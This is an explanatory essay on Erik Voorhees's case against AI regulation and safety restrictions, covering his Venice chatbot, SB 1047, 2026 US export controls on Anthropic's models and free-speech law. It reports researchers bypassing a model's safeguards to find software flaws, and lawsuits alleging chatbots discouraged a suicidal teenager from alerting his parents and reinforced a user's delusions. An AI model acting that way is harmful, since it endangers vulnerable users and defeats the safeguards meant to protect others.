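# Erik Voorhees on AI regulation, government control and existential risk

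## Who Erik Voorhees is and the principle he argues from

Erik Voorhees is an American entrepreneur who worked in bitcoin and cryptocurrency for more than a decade before he turned to artificial intelligence. He is co-founder and chief executive of Venice, a chatbot service that opened on 10 May 2024 as a private, uncensored alternative to ChatGPT. He has argued in an essay, posts on X and interviews that government regulation of AI and the safety measures large developers build into their products mainly strengthen those developers and the state. His principle, which he calls the separation of mind and state, is that no government or other monopoly should control machine intelligence, just as no government should control religion.

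The people Voorhees disagrees with have several worries. Some fear misuse, meaning harm that a person does with an AI system's help. Others worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers and users intend. Misalignment could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The gravest worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Developers and lawmakers cite all of these as grounds for safety restrictions, which limit what a model may answer or do, or who may use it. Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which usually come from one of a few large companies. Restrictions are hard to enforce on open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone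 with the hardware can then run or alter them.

### From SatoshiDICE to Venice

Voorhees's early venture SatoshiDICE was a gambling site that took bets and paid winnings in bitcoin. It led to his first encounter with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. According to the SEC (2014), SatoshiDICE sold 13 million shares to the public between August 2012 and February 2013 for 50,600 bitcoins, then worth about $722,659. A smaller venture, FeedZeBirds, had raised 2,600 bitcoins the same way in May 2012. Voorhees promoted both offerings online and registered neither. He settled in June 2014 without admitting or denying the findings. He gave up $15,843.98 in profits, paid a $35,000 penalty, and agreed not to take part in any unregistered securities offering for virtual currency for five years. SatoshiDICE had bought back its shares before the settlement. Investors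 received fewer bitcoins than they had paid, but those bitcoins were worth about $3.8 million because the price had soared.

The SEC also took action against his next company, the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift. It found that from 2014 until early 2021 ShapeShift took the other side of every customer's trade, in at least 79 crypto assets at its peak, and that some of those assets were securities, which made the company an unregistered dealer (SEC, 2024). ShapeShift settled for $275,000 on 5 March 2024, again without admitting or denying the findings, nearly three years after it announced it was winding down its corporate structure. Sympathisers see the wind-down as a matter of principle. The Advocates of Self-Government's *Can a Privacy-Based Ecosystem Unlock the Self-Governed Mind?*, a libertarian appreciation of his work, describes Voorhees as decentralising the exchange to put it beyond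 the reach of both owners and the state.

Both cases concerned a failure to register, and neither involved a charge of fraud. Lawyers writing in Law360 (2024) complained that the SEC had alleged no harm to any ShapeShift customer and had explained very little about why the assets counted as securities. In an interview after Venice's launch, Voorhees and a colleague called the agency's approach to crypto "a joke", according to show notes from the crypto outlet Unchained. A founder with this history could easily come to see regulation as paperwork that protects nobody. But securities registration is only one narrow kind of regulation, and little follows from it about technologies that might injure people who never chose to use them.

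Venice opened about nine weeks after the ShapeShift settlement. SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026) names Voorhees's co-founder as Jesse Proudman, who had earlier sold a cloud-computing company to IBM.

### The essay and its analogy

Voorhees set out his principle in "The Separation of Mind and State", an essay that accompanied the launch. Axios (2024) said it was about the new app and linked the separation of church and state to a separation of the state and AI. The podcaster Gabriel Custodiet, who later interviewed Voorhees, directs listeners to it as the "explanation of project". The essay is therefore both a political argument and a product announcement. The passage Axios quoted, in which Voorhees asks whether users of the leading apps are talking to "a multi-billion dollar bias simulator", serves both purposes equally well.

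Voorhees went through the analogy step by step in *Brainstorm, Summarize Documents, Research, Write, and Edit Your Text in Seconds*, an interview with Chris (2025) on 26 April 2025. He began by claiming that central powers have always tried to capture the systems at the foundation of society. His first example was religion. Church and state separated over several centuries, and he credits the separation with both religious liberty and a more objective government.

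The second step is language. In the 1990s the cypherpunks, a loose movement of programmers and privacy activists, spread encryption software so that people could write to one another without officials reading their messages. The US government then treated strong encryption as a munition under its export rules, and in 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device that would have let officials with legal authority decrypt phone calls. It later dropped the chip, and by 2000 it had loosened most of the export rules. The third step is money, which bitcoin's pioneers tried to free from state control with a currency that no central bank issues. The last step is machine intelligence. If people reject monopolies over religion, speech and money, Voorhees asks, shouldn't they also reject one over intelligence?

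The whole series depends on the premise that "foundational institutions of society should not be monopolized by any specific group of people". Few readers will object to this as stated, but it is hard to decide what it covers and what it forbids.

The earlier steps are less alike than the list suggests. Established churches held legal privileges, and central banks still issue legal tender, so both cases involved a state monopoly or something close to one. No government had a monopoly on language in the 1990s, when the dispute was over whether officials could read private messages and control the export of encryption tools. Bitcoin hasn't separated money from the state either, since most people still earn, spend and pay tax in currencies that governments issue. The cypherpunks and the bitcoin pioneers did create an alternative that governments found hard to shut down. If "separation" means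 only that such an alternative exists, the analogy holds up rather well and Venice is a fair attempt at the next one, but this is a much weaker demand than the phrase "separation of church and state" brings to mind.

Voorhees uses the word "mind" in two senses. Sometimes he means the machine, as when he asks Chris who should control "this new form of mind". But a chatbot is a product that several companies sell in competing versions, whereas a church has members, clergy and doctrine, and a currency depends on many people accepting the same token. At other times he means the user's own thinking, as when he says that the thoughts people develop with a machine are none of Venice's business to regulate. His case is strongest in this second sense, because working through a religious doubt or a political idea with a chatbot is close to keeping a diary, and liberal societies have good reasons to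 protect diaries from the state.

That argument weakens as AI systems begin to act. In the same interview, Voorhees looks forward to agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for a person, and expects them to handle billing disputes, paperwork and preliminary diagnoses. An agent that contests a bill has to deal with a hospital or a shop, and freedom of thought does not settle what the agent may do to the other party.

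The slogan mentions only the state, but the premise rules out control by any group. Venice's chief operating officer, Teana Baker-Taylor (2024), stated the wider version in *The Future of AI*, telling a developers' conference that no entity, "private or public", should have the power to monopolise truth. The two versions can conflict. Separation restrains governments, but preventing monopoly may call for government action, such as an antitrust case against a dominant AI company or a law that makes it open its systems to rivals. Voorhees resolves the conflict by claiming that regulation of AI ends in regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry come to serve its largest firms. If he is right, asking the state to break up private power is self-defeating. But this is an empirical claim about how regulation turns out, and the history of church and state does not establish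 it.

Even if machine intelligence did belong on the list, separation would not exempt it from law. Thomas Jefferson wrote of a "wall of separation between Church & State", but *A Wall of Separation between Church and State*, published in the Ayn Rand Institute's journal *New Ideal*, warns that the metaphor alone is too imprecise to explain the principle or the reasons for it. The institute itself generally opposes regulation. American courts have had to define the principle more precisely. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), the Supreme Court quoted Jefferson's wall and upheld a Mormon man's conviction for bigamy. In 2012 it held unanimously that the government may not interfere in a church's choice of ministers. Churches therefore control their own doctrine and clergy, but they must still obey fire codes and answer in court for fraud.

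Applied to AI, this pattern would rule out a law dictating which political or religious views chatbots endorse, but it would allow a law requiring developers to secure their servers or report accidents. A ban on models giving instructions for making a weapon doesn't fit clearly in either category, because it restricts content on account of a danger outside the conversation. Voorhees's reply, as he told Chris, is that creating content harms nobody and that the harm lies in what a bad actor later does. That is a claim about speech, however, and he would need to defend it separately from the comparison with churches.

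In Voorhees's own case, Bitcoin did not exempt SatoshiDICE's shares from securities registration, as the SEC stressed when it announced the settlement. He may well think that outcome unjust, but in practice the separation of money and state has so far meant a currency outside government control whose users remain subject to general law.

### How Venice handles a prompt

Venice's design is Voorhees's attempt to put the principle into practice. When a user types a prompt in the browser, Venice encrypts it and sends it through a proxy, an intermediary server, to the computers that run the model. According to Axios, those computers do not receive the user's identity. The answer streams back by the same route. Voorhees told Chris that the system then deletes the prompt, and that the only lasting record of the conversation is in the user's browser. If this works as he describes, Venice would have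 no transcripts to give a government that obtained a court order.

It would still find something, because Venice knows a user's email and IP address, as Voorhees concedes, although he adds that both "can easily be pseudonymous". Prompts are also less hidden than "private" may suggest. In the ordinary service, the machine that runs the model has to hold the prompt in readable form while it works, and people do type names, employers and symptoms into chatbots. According to The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026), paying subscribers can get end-to-end encryption with certain models, which implies that other users don't have it. Venice also offers closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A prompt to one of those reaches that company's systems without the user's identity, but with whatever the user wrote.

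An ordinary user also can't check whether a remote computer has deleted anything. Unchained's notes for a later podcast with Voorhees describe "provable privacy" as a Sisyphean technical challenge, which is franker than what some of his admirers say. The Advocates of Self-Government present Venice as a sanctuary for a journalist under an authoritarian regime and say providers handle only fragments of a computation. A journalist in that position would be better off relying on Voorhees's own description, which mentions email and IP addresses.

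According to Unchained, Voorhees and Baker-Taylor intended in 2024 for Venice to eventually run on Morpheus or a similar network, in which many independent owners supply the computing power. But by July 2026 Venice was leasing its processors and planning its own data center. There are sound business reasons for that, but users who distrust central control will be trusting a single company with more of the system.

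### His commercial stake

Voorhees has a large financial stake in the argument. Venice raised its first outside capital in July 2026, $65 million at a $1 billion equity valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Dragonfly. The Block reported that the investors received 8.98% of the company, plus 1.5 million of its VVV tokens and the right to buy 5 million more over eight years for about $66.5 million. Venice says it had 3 million users as of April 2026, though that figure does not show how many are active or pay. It also says it became profitable in the first quarter, and its annualised revenue is reportedly above $70 million.

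VVV is a cryptocurrency token that gives its holders access to Venice's computing capacity. Voorhees told Chris in 2025 that someone who locks up, or stakes, 1% of the tokens gets 1% of the capacity Venice makes available to outside software, indefinitely, and also earns a yield. Venice spends part of its revenue on buying and destroying tokens, which tends to support the price. The company is the largest holder, with more than 30 million of the roughly 80 million tokens in existence, and Voorhees says neither it nor its team has ever sold any.

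The value of that holding depends on demand for the kind of AI he advocates, and restrictions on his competitors may add to it. On 13 June 2026 BanklessTimes' *Venice Token (VVV) Price Jumps as US Bans Anthropic Fable for Foreigners* (2026) reported a high of $17.70, up 40% from the week's low. At that price Venice's tokens would be worth over $530 million on paper. The token was already rallying, so the headline is weak evidence that the ban caused the jump. Still, when a government closes off a leading model, some of its users may turn to Venice. Voorhees opposes restrictions that could well make his company richer, which counts somewhat against the idea that he argues only from self-interest. His financial interest is clearer when he criticises the restrictions that rival companies build into their chatbots, because Venice's main selling point is that it doesn't have them.

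## Why he thinks AI regulation serves large companies and the state

Voorhees has two objections to regulating AI, which he tends to combine. He thinks rules protect the companies that already lead the industry, and that they give officials power over those companies and, through them, over the public. In 2024 he expressed both objections when he spoke of AI firms being "in bed with the government". The objections need to be assessed separately, because a government order can harm a leading company and still make the state more powerful.

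### How the argument works

Voorhees argues that the few firms that build the best models depend on the goodwill of governments, which buy their products and can restrict their exports. In his view, new rules add fixed costs that large firms can absorb and small rivals can't. Some rules also make companies keep records of who uses their systems, and officials can then demand those records. He concludes that a company that needs the government's approval will adjust what its models say to keep it.

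Voorhees makes some of these points himself, including those about the closeness of firms and government and the worry over models' output. Unchained's notes on his 2024 interview mention governments manipulating information for their own benefit, and companies censoring their models to please Beijing and enter the Chinese market. The notes also describe chatbot companies' stores of user data as honeypots, though for hackers rather than officials.

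Voorhees's record is less clear on how a rule becomes an advantage for a large company. The outline of The Block's *It doesn't matter if AI scares you, it's inevitable* (2024), an interview with him and Baker-Taylor, has a segment on "regulatory inefficiencies". The summary of his conversation with Custodiet on Watchman Privacy mentions "unintended side effects" of regulating AI. Neither explains how the advantage arises, so the argument about fixed costs has to come from people who share his conclusion. On a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a speaker says that a startup of a few engineers has no head of policy to follow what states and federal agencies are doing, even though it is trying to compete with Microsoft or Google.

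Suppose, for example, that a law requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $5 million a year on outside testing, a compliance team and an annual audit. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the law, while a rival with $20 million in revenue would spend 25%. If the rival had been earning a 15% profit, or $3 million, it would now lose $2 million a year and have to raise prices, find an investor or close. The large company might be willing to pay $5 million for a law that removes several such rivals.

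This argument depends on the law applying to "every developer". If the law exempts anyone who spends less than $100 million on training a model, the large company pays a compliance cost that its smaller rival does not. A startup would pay only once it spent $100 million on training a model, and the first year's compliance would then add 5% to that cost. Even without an exemption, a heavier burden on small firms does not amount to regulatory capture. Food hygiene rules burden a small kitchen more than a restaurant chain, and most people would still keep them.

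Incumbents sometimes write rules against challengers. In a talk reported by Fortune (2023), Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark described the case of Tropos Networks, a company Benchmark had invested in, whose equipment let cities offer free wi-fi downtown. Gurley said that when Philadelphia took an interest, Verizon and Comcast used lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature, and that similar rules spread to other states. He then showed a headline about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urging the Senate to regulate AI. The Pennsylvania bills protected incumbents directly, however, and further evidence is needed to show that AI safety rules have the same effect.

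### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is a good test of the claim about incumbents because the large companies had to take sides. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, protect the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

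OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators adopted many of them. In August 2024 it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected in part that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Voorhees discussed the bill that year with Nathaniel Whittemore, host of the AI Daily Brief podcast, in the episode *What Freedom Means In the Age of AI*. According to the episode's description, he gave his perspective on the risks of centralising AI under government control and on decentralised, open-source alternatives. The description does not include his position on the bill, and he does not appear to have published one elsewhere.

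SB 1047 appears to count against the claim that regulation serves incumbents. Its threshold exempted nearly every startup, and three of the companies that would have borne the cost fought it. The better argument for Voorhees's side is that the bill could have hurt small companies that build on other people's models. A developer that published its weights would have remained responsible for most modified versions, unless someone else spent more than $10 million on retraining. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, might have responded by publishing less, leaving a business like Venice with fewer models to offer even though the law would not have applied to it. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, discussed the objections about startups and open models in an interview with 80,000 Hours, so its supporters knew of the problem. But "capture" is a poor name for this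 harm, because it would have been a side effect of a bill that large companies opposed.

The bill offers a little more support for the claim about state power. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to record the identity of any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model. That requirement fits the argument, but it would have applied only to a handful of very large customers, not to people typing questions into a chatbot.

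In 2025, Newsom signed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, a successor to the vetoed bill. It relies mainly on disclosure and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it too spares the small rival in the example above.

### The export controls of June 2026

The claim about state power has much better evidence in what happened to Anthropic. On 9 June 2026, the company released Fable 5, its most powerful public model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.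 The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls because Amazon researchers reported that they had got round the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's tests found that older and weaker models could do the same. The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

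Voorhees commented on this case in reply to a post arguing that AI platforms might now have to verify their users' citizenship. The Block's *Venice and Morpheus tokens climb* (2026) quotes his response, "There's a reason we built Venice." The worry was reasonable, since the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish users' nationality. Anthropic avoided the question of nationality for the time being by suspending access for everyone.

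Anthropic already held other records, because it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards. It adopted this policy on its own initiative, but a government could still try to obtain the data through the courts. Voorhees's concern about records therefore applies to voluntary safety measures as much as to regulation, and it counts in favour of Venice's design.

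The order also changed what a model would answer. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and it acknowledged that the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The filter concerns software flaws rather than politics, but officials still influenced a model's output by pressuring one company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Bove adds that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the company was preparing to list its shares. The designation and the planned listing gave Anthropic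 strong reasons to keep officials happy.

The shutdown gives less support to his claim that regulation serves large companies. Anthropic was worth nearly $1 trillion and lost its best product for 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's largest American rival, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Chinese developer Zhipu visibly benefited. It launched an open-weight model the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as proof that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

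The settlement suits large companies better than the order did. Anthropic promised the government early access to new models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing, and it began drafting an industry standard on safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A developer with twenty employees could not offer the same. If these voluntary promises become a condition of releasing a powerful model, Voorhees will have a much better example of regulatory capture than SB 1047.

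The episode doesn't support his remedy. Officials used an existing export power without publishing a standard or giving detailed reasons, and many critics of the order wanted clearer law. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two policy analysts who usually favour light regulation, warned of a "Sword of Damocles" over every lab, in remarks reprinted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). Writing for the digital rights group EFF, Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued for limits on the government's own power to punish AI companies. A statute that defined when officials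 may block a model, and let a court check them, would restrain the state more than having no AI law, which would leave the export power in place. Voorhees could answer that a written blocking power would encourage officials to use it more often, and there isn't yet a record to settle that.

### Open-weight models and Anthropic's bill

A month later the dispute moved to the kind of model Venice depends on. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American systems, and US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Voorhees does not appear to have commented publicly on this dispute, although Venice had a lot at stake.

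*Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 other startups made the capture argument, warning that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic. But large companies also defended open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter doing so on 24 July, and OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend. By early August the letter had 235 corporate signatures, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", which is close to Voorhees's view of concentration.

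Anthropic didn't sign. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the company would not stop "until they kneecap open source". In March he had accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy", though MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that he also allowed for an ideological motive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban, and that a ban would shield American firms from competition without stopping bad actors. In the same statement, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

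Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, dismissed this as a ban on everything that makes open models good. He regards distillation as a form of learning and thinks restrictions would leave the world building on Chinese tools. The testing proposal can also favor closed developers, even if everyone faces the same tests. A closed developer whose model fails can add filters, monitor its customers and try again. Someone who publishes weights can't add filters or monitor users after release, as Amodei himself points out, so a capable open model might never pass. But there is a real reason for this difference, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model either. The commercial benefit to Anthropic doesn't show whether the danger is large enough to justify the test.

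Anthropic's later proposals bring the company closer to writing its own rules. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such risks within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the labs could pay these evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

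*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026). He had already published his own demands, which went further in several respects. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists mandatory testing, evaluators inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, government power to block internal training as well as releases, and limits on how fast AI capabilities advance.

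Of the three cases, the draft bill best supports the claim about incumbents. A leading company privately wrote the terms of its own supervision and proposed that supervised companies pay their examiners. That arrangement worked badly in finance, where banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds before the 2008 crash. The November principles support the claim less well, because a company trying only to protect its lead would be unlikely to invite outsiders into its offices or propose that the state have the power to stop its training runs. However, a limit on the speed of AI development might still benefit whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

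The proposals would give the state a standing authority over AI development that no statute now provides, which Voorhees's principle clearly rules out. But the October draft would also have limited that power by setting a high standard for blocking a model. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the June order would have fallen far short of that standard.

### Companies that lobby against regulation

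The obvious reply to Voorhees is that large companies put much of their effort into fighting regulation, as they did over SB 1047 and open weights. In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly called Donald Trump about a proposed AI regulator. According to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), both designs then under consideration left industry in charge, and earlier proposals for binding review had become voluntary. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a pro-Trump political committee in January (Fortune, 2026). Companies can capture a government by keeping its rules weak, and deregulation would not prevent that.

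One answer is that companies resist regulation while they can, then try to shape what they cannot stop. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which supports AI regulation, says that public fear has made blanket opposition untenable and that every AI chief executive is now trying to get into "the driver's seat". This is plausible and would explain Anthropic's draft. But if a company's support for a rule proves capture, and its opposition proves only that capture hasn't happened yet, nothing a company does could count against Voorhees's argument.

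Better evidence of whether AI rules favor large companies would be whether they exempt small developers, who sets and pays for the tests, and whether leading firms gain market share after a law takes effect. By those measures, SB 1047 seems fairly free of this bias, and a system of examiners paid by the labs looks worse. Size thresholds and publicly funded testing can partly address the problem Voorhees describes, but his general opposition to regulation overlooks them.

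### What his own stake shows

Voorhees attributes other people's support for regulation to their interests, so his own are relevant too. After the June order, Venice's token rose about 14% in 24 hours, to $16.37, according to The Block. That is a paper gain of about $60 million on the company's own holding.

But in March, Venice's token had jumped 35% after Voorhees announced that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent platform, recommended Venice as a private model provider, according to Whale Alert's *Venice (VVV) jumps 35% to $640M FDV* (2026). Ordinary product news had moved the token more than the federal order did. By 28 June, with Fable 5 still unavailable, the token was slipping back, according to CoinMarketCap's *Venice Token (VVV) Drops 3.16% Amid AI Token Correction* (2026). Venice's open models were also less capable than the ones Anthropic had switched off, so customers who needed Fable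 5's abilities could not simply switch to them.

His interest also depends on the restriction. The June order may have helped Venice, but a ban on open-weight models would badly hurt the company, as would a testing rule that few such models could pass, so opposing those measures would serve him directly.

Voorhees's stake in Venice doesn't make him wrong about regulation. Amodei has more money at stake in the same questions and reaches different conclusions, and the startups that warned of ruin in July had an interest too. A financial stake is a reason to ask for evidence beyond the speaker's word. In Voorhees's case, that evidence is strong on the state's power over AI companies but patchy on the claim that safety laws favour the largest of them. Anthropic, which he criticises, has a commercial interest in regulation, but that doesn't refute its warnings about dangerous models either.

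## Why he treats safety restrictions as censorship

Voorhees responds to warnings about dangerous models by arguing that an exchange with a chatbot is speech, and that speech alone cannot hurt anyone. He thinks harm begins only when a person acts on the result, so the law may punish that act, but nobody should limit the exchange. On this view, a safety restriction is censorship, whether a legislature or a developer imposes it.

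In 2024 Voorhees compared a chatbot with a search engine, which also finds information that a criminal could use. In April 2025 he told Chris that speech with a machine "cannot be unethical, because there is no victim". When Chris raised unchecked misinformation, he replied "checked by whom?" and said that truth emerges from free competition between ideas. He thought the risk from bad actors was no better a reason to limit speech with a machine than to limit "speech with a pencil". He said of people who worry about safety at the expense of free speech that "we don't care to address them", although his pencil comparison does address their concern briefly. In July 2026 he also cited the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches.

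Some of the refusals he objected to at Venice's launch were silly. Unchained's notes on his 2024 interview mention chatbots that would not create images of white people. Few would claim that such a refusal prevents an injury. Refusing to help plan an attack could prevent one, but his argument against refusals applies equally to both.

### Company refusals and official pressure

The First Amendment binds the government, so a company does not breach it by refusing a user's request, however foolish the refusal. The amendment may even protect the company's choice. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers have a right to editorial control over their training data and guardrails, much as a newspaper has over its pages. Venice exercises the same kind of control. Voorhees told Chris that the company tests models for censorship and keeps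 some off its platform. A law requiring OpenAI to answer every request would face much the same objection as a law requiring Venice to refuse requests.

People can still call a private company's refusal to answer censorship in the everyday sense, and it would matter a great deal if one company decided what everyone could ask. But users who dislike one chatbot's limits can switch to another, as Venice's customers do.

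A company's refusal can become a constitutional problem if officials pressured it to refuse. The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* explains that in this 2024 case, the Supreme Court said an official may not coerce a private party into suppressing speech on her behalf. Officials may still argue and persuade. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line between convincing and coercing as fine, and much depends on whether the official makes a threat.

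Missouri's attorney general came close to that line in 2025, when he pressed AI companies over what their chatbots said about Donald Trump. The law professor Genevieve Lakier told Platformer, in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, that his power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change those answers. A court ruled against federal officials in a similar dispute over social media in April 2026, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026). Two months later, Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz proposed the JAWBONE Act to curb such pressure, whose victims currently have few remedies, according to Techdirt. Such a law would directly serve Voorhees's purpose without changing safety rules.

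Retaliation is hard to prove, as Anthropic found when it challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. One federal judge held that the label unlawfully punished the company for its speech (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. A company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. The majority accepted the first two points but rejected the third, according to extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon had given Anthropic a place in a $200 million contract even though it had advocated limits on AI for years, and acted only after the company refused a term allowing "all lawful uses" of its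 models.

The dispute counts against the idea that safety restrictions extend state power, because Anthropic was defending its restrictions against a government that wanted them removed.

### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

The first step of Voorhees's argument has respectable legal support. In *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold says that readers can set aside the rights of AI companies because the user has a right to receive information. His precedents include *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. As Dobson Santiago points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026), the foreign governments that sent it had doubtful First Amendment claims, but the Americans who wanted to read it had claims of their own. By the same reasoning, a user can have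 a right to receive a chatbot's output even if the chatbot has no rights.

Lawyers at a September 2026 briefing for Congress broadly agreed that users have such an interest but differed over how much it covers (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do in building a chatbot is expressive but that a lot of it is not.

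The courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output is speech. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued its maker, Character Technologies. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

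Even if AI output is speech, some regulation would still be allowed. In February 2026 an appeals court ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that published computer files for 3D-printed guns. McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill* quotes the court's view that "blanket protection" for code as speech is not viable, although the judges did not say that gun files could never qualify. Voorhees's position requires something close to blanket protection, because he thinks no exchange with a machine justifies a limit.

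His appeal to the Fourth Amendment concerns a different problem. A law that made companies search every conversation for the police would raise a serious Fourth Amendment question, but making a model refuse certain requests involves no search. The amendment also gives limited protection to records people hand to a company, though the Supreme Court strengthened it for phone-location data in 2018. Deleting the transcripts, as Venice says it does, is a more dependable safeguard.

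### Whether a conversation can have a victim

McHugh reports that a public database lists 19 deaths connected to AI use from January 2025 through July 2026. People have cited chatbot conversations as a direct or contributing factor in at least a dozen suicides, two murders and a mass shooting.

One of the dead was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. ChatGPT encouraged him to seek support at first, then stopped. According to his parents' lawsuit, it told him it had seen more of him than his brother had, and it discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his parents to step in. Another lawsuit concerns Christian Faith Madison, who was 29. Her family alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her belief that she was a prophet, even after she said she had been in hospital for her mental health and feared she was delusional.

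These cases don't establish how many people would be alive without chatbots. Lawsuits give one side's account, people in despair often turn to whatever is at hand, and hundreds of millions of people use these products. Voorhees does not appear to have discussed the deaths, and his argument is weak because it doesn't cover them. It assumes that a user might hurt somebody else, whom the law can protect by punishing the act. When a user dies by suicide, the act is the victim's own and there is nobody to punish.

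He could reply that adults are responsible for what they do with advice. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) cites a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a flooded trench, where he drowned. The court held that the man owed the visitor no duty, since an adult in full possession of his faculties can reject what he hears. But Raine was a child, and Madison had told the chatbot that she doubted her own judgement. Courts also sometimes hold the speaker responsible. McHugh cites the case of Michelle Carter, who was sentenced to 15 months in prison in Massachusetts in 2017 for pressing her boyfriend to go through with suicide.

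Families sue a chatbot's developer because the chatbot can't go to prison. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks most of these suits should fail. He relies on a case in which two foragers ate mushrooms that an encyclopedia listed as safe and needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the publisher liable for the ideas in the book. Dobson Santiago would let courts regulate a chatbot's design, including whether it checks users' ages, while protecting the ideas it expresses. He admits that this distinction is fragile, because when a system is built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative messages, the defect is in the messages themselves.

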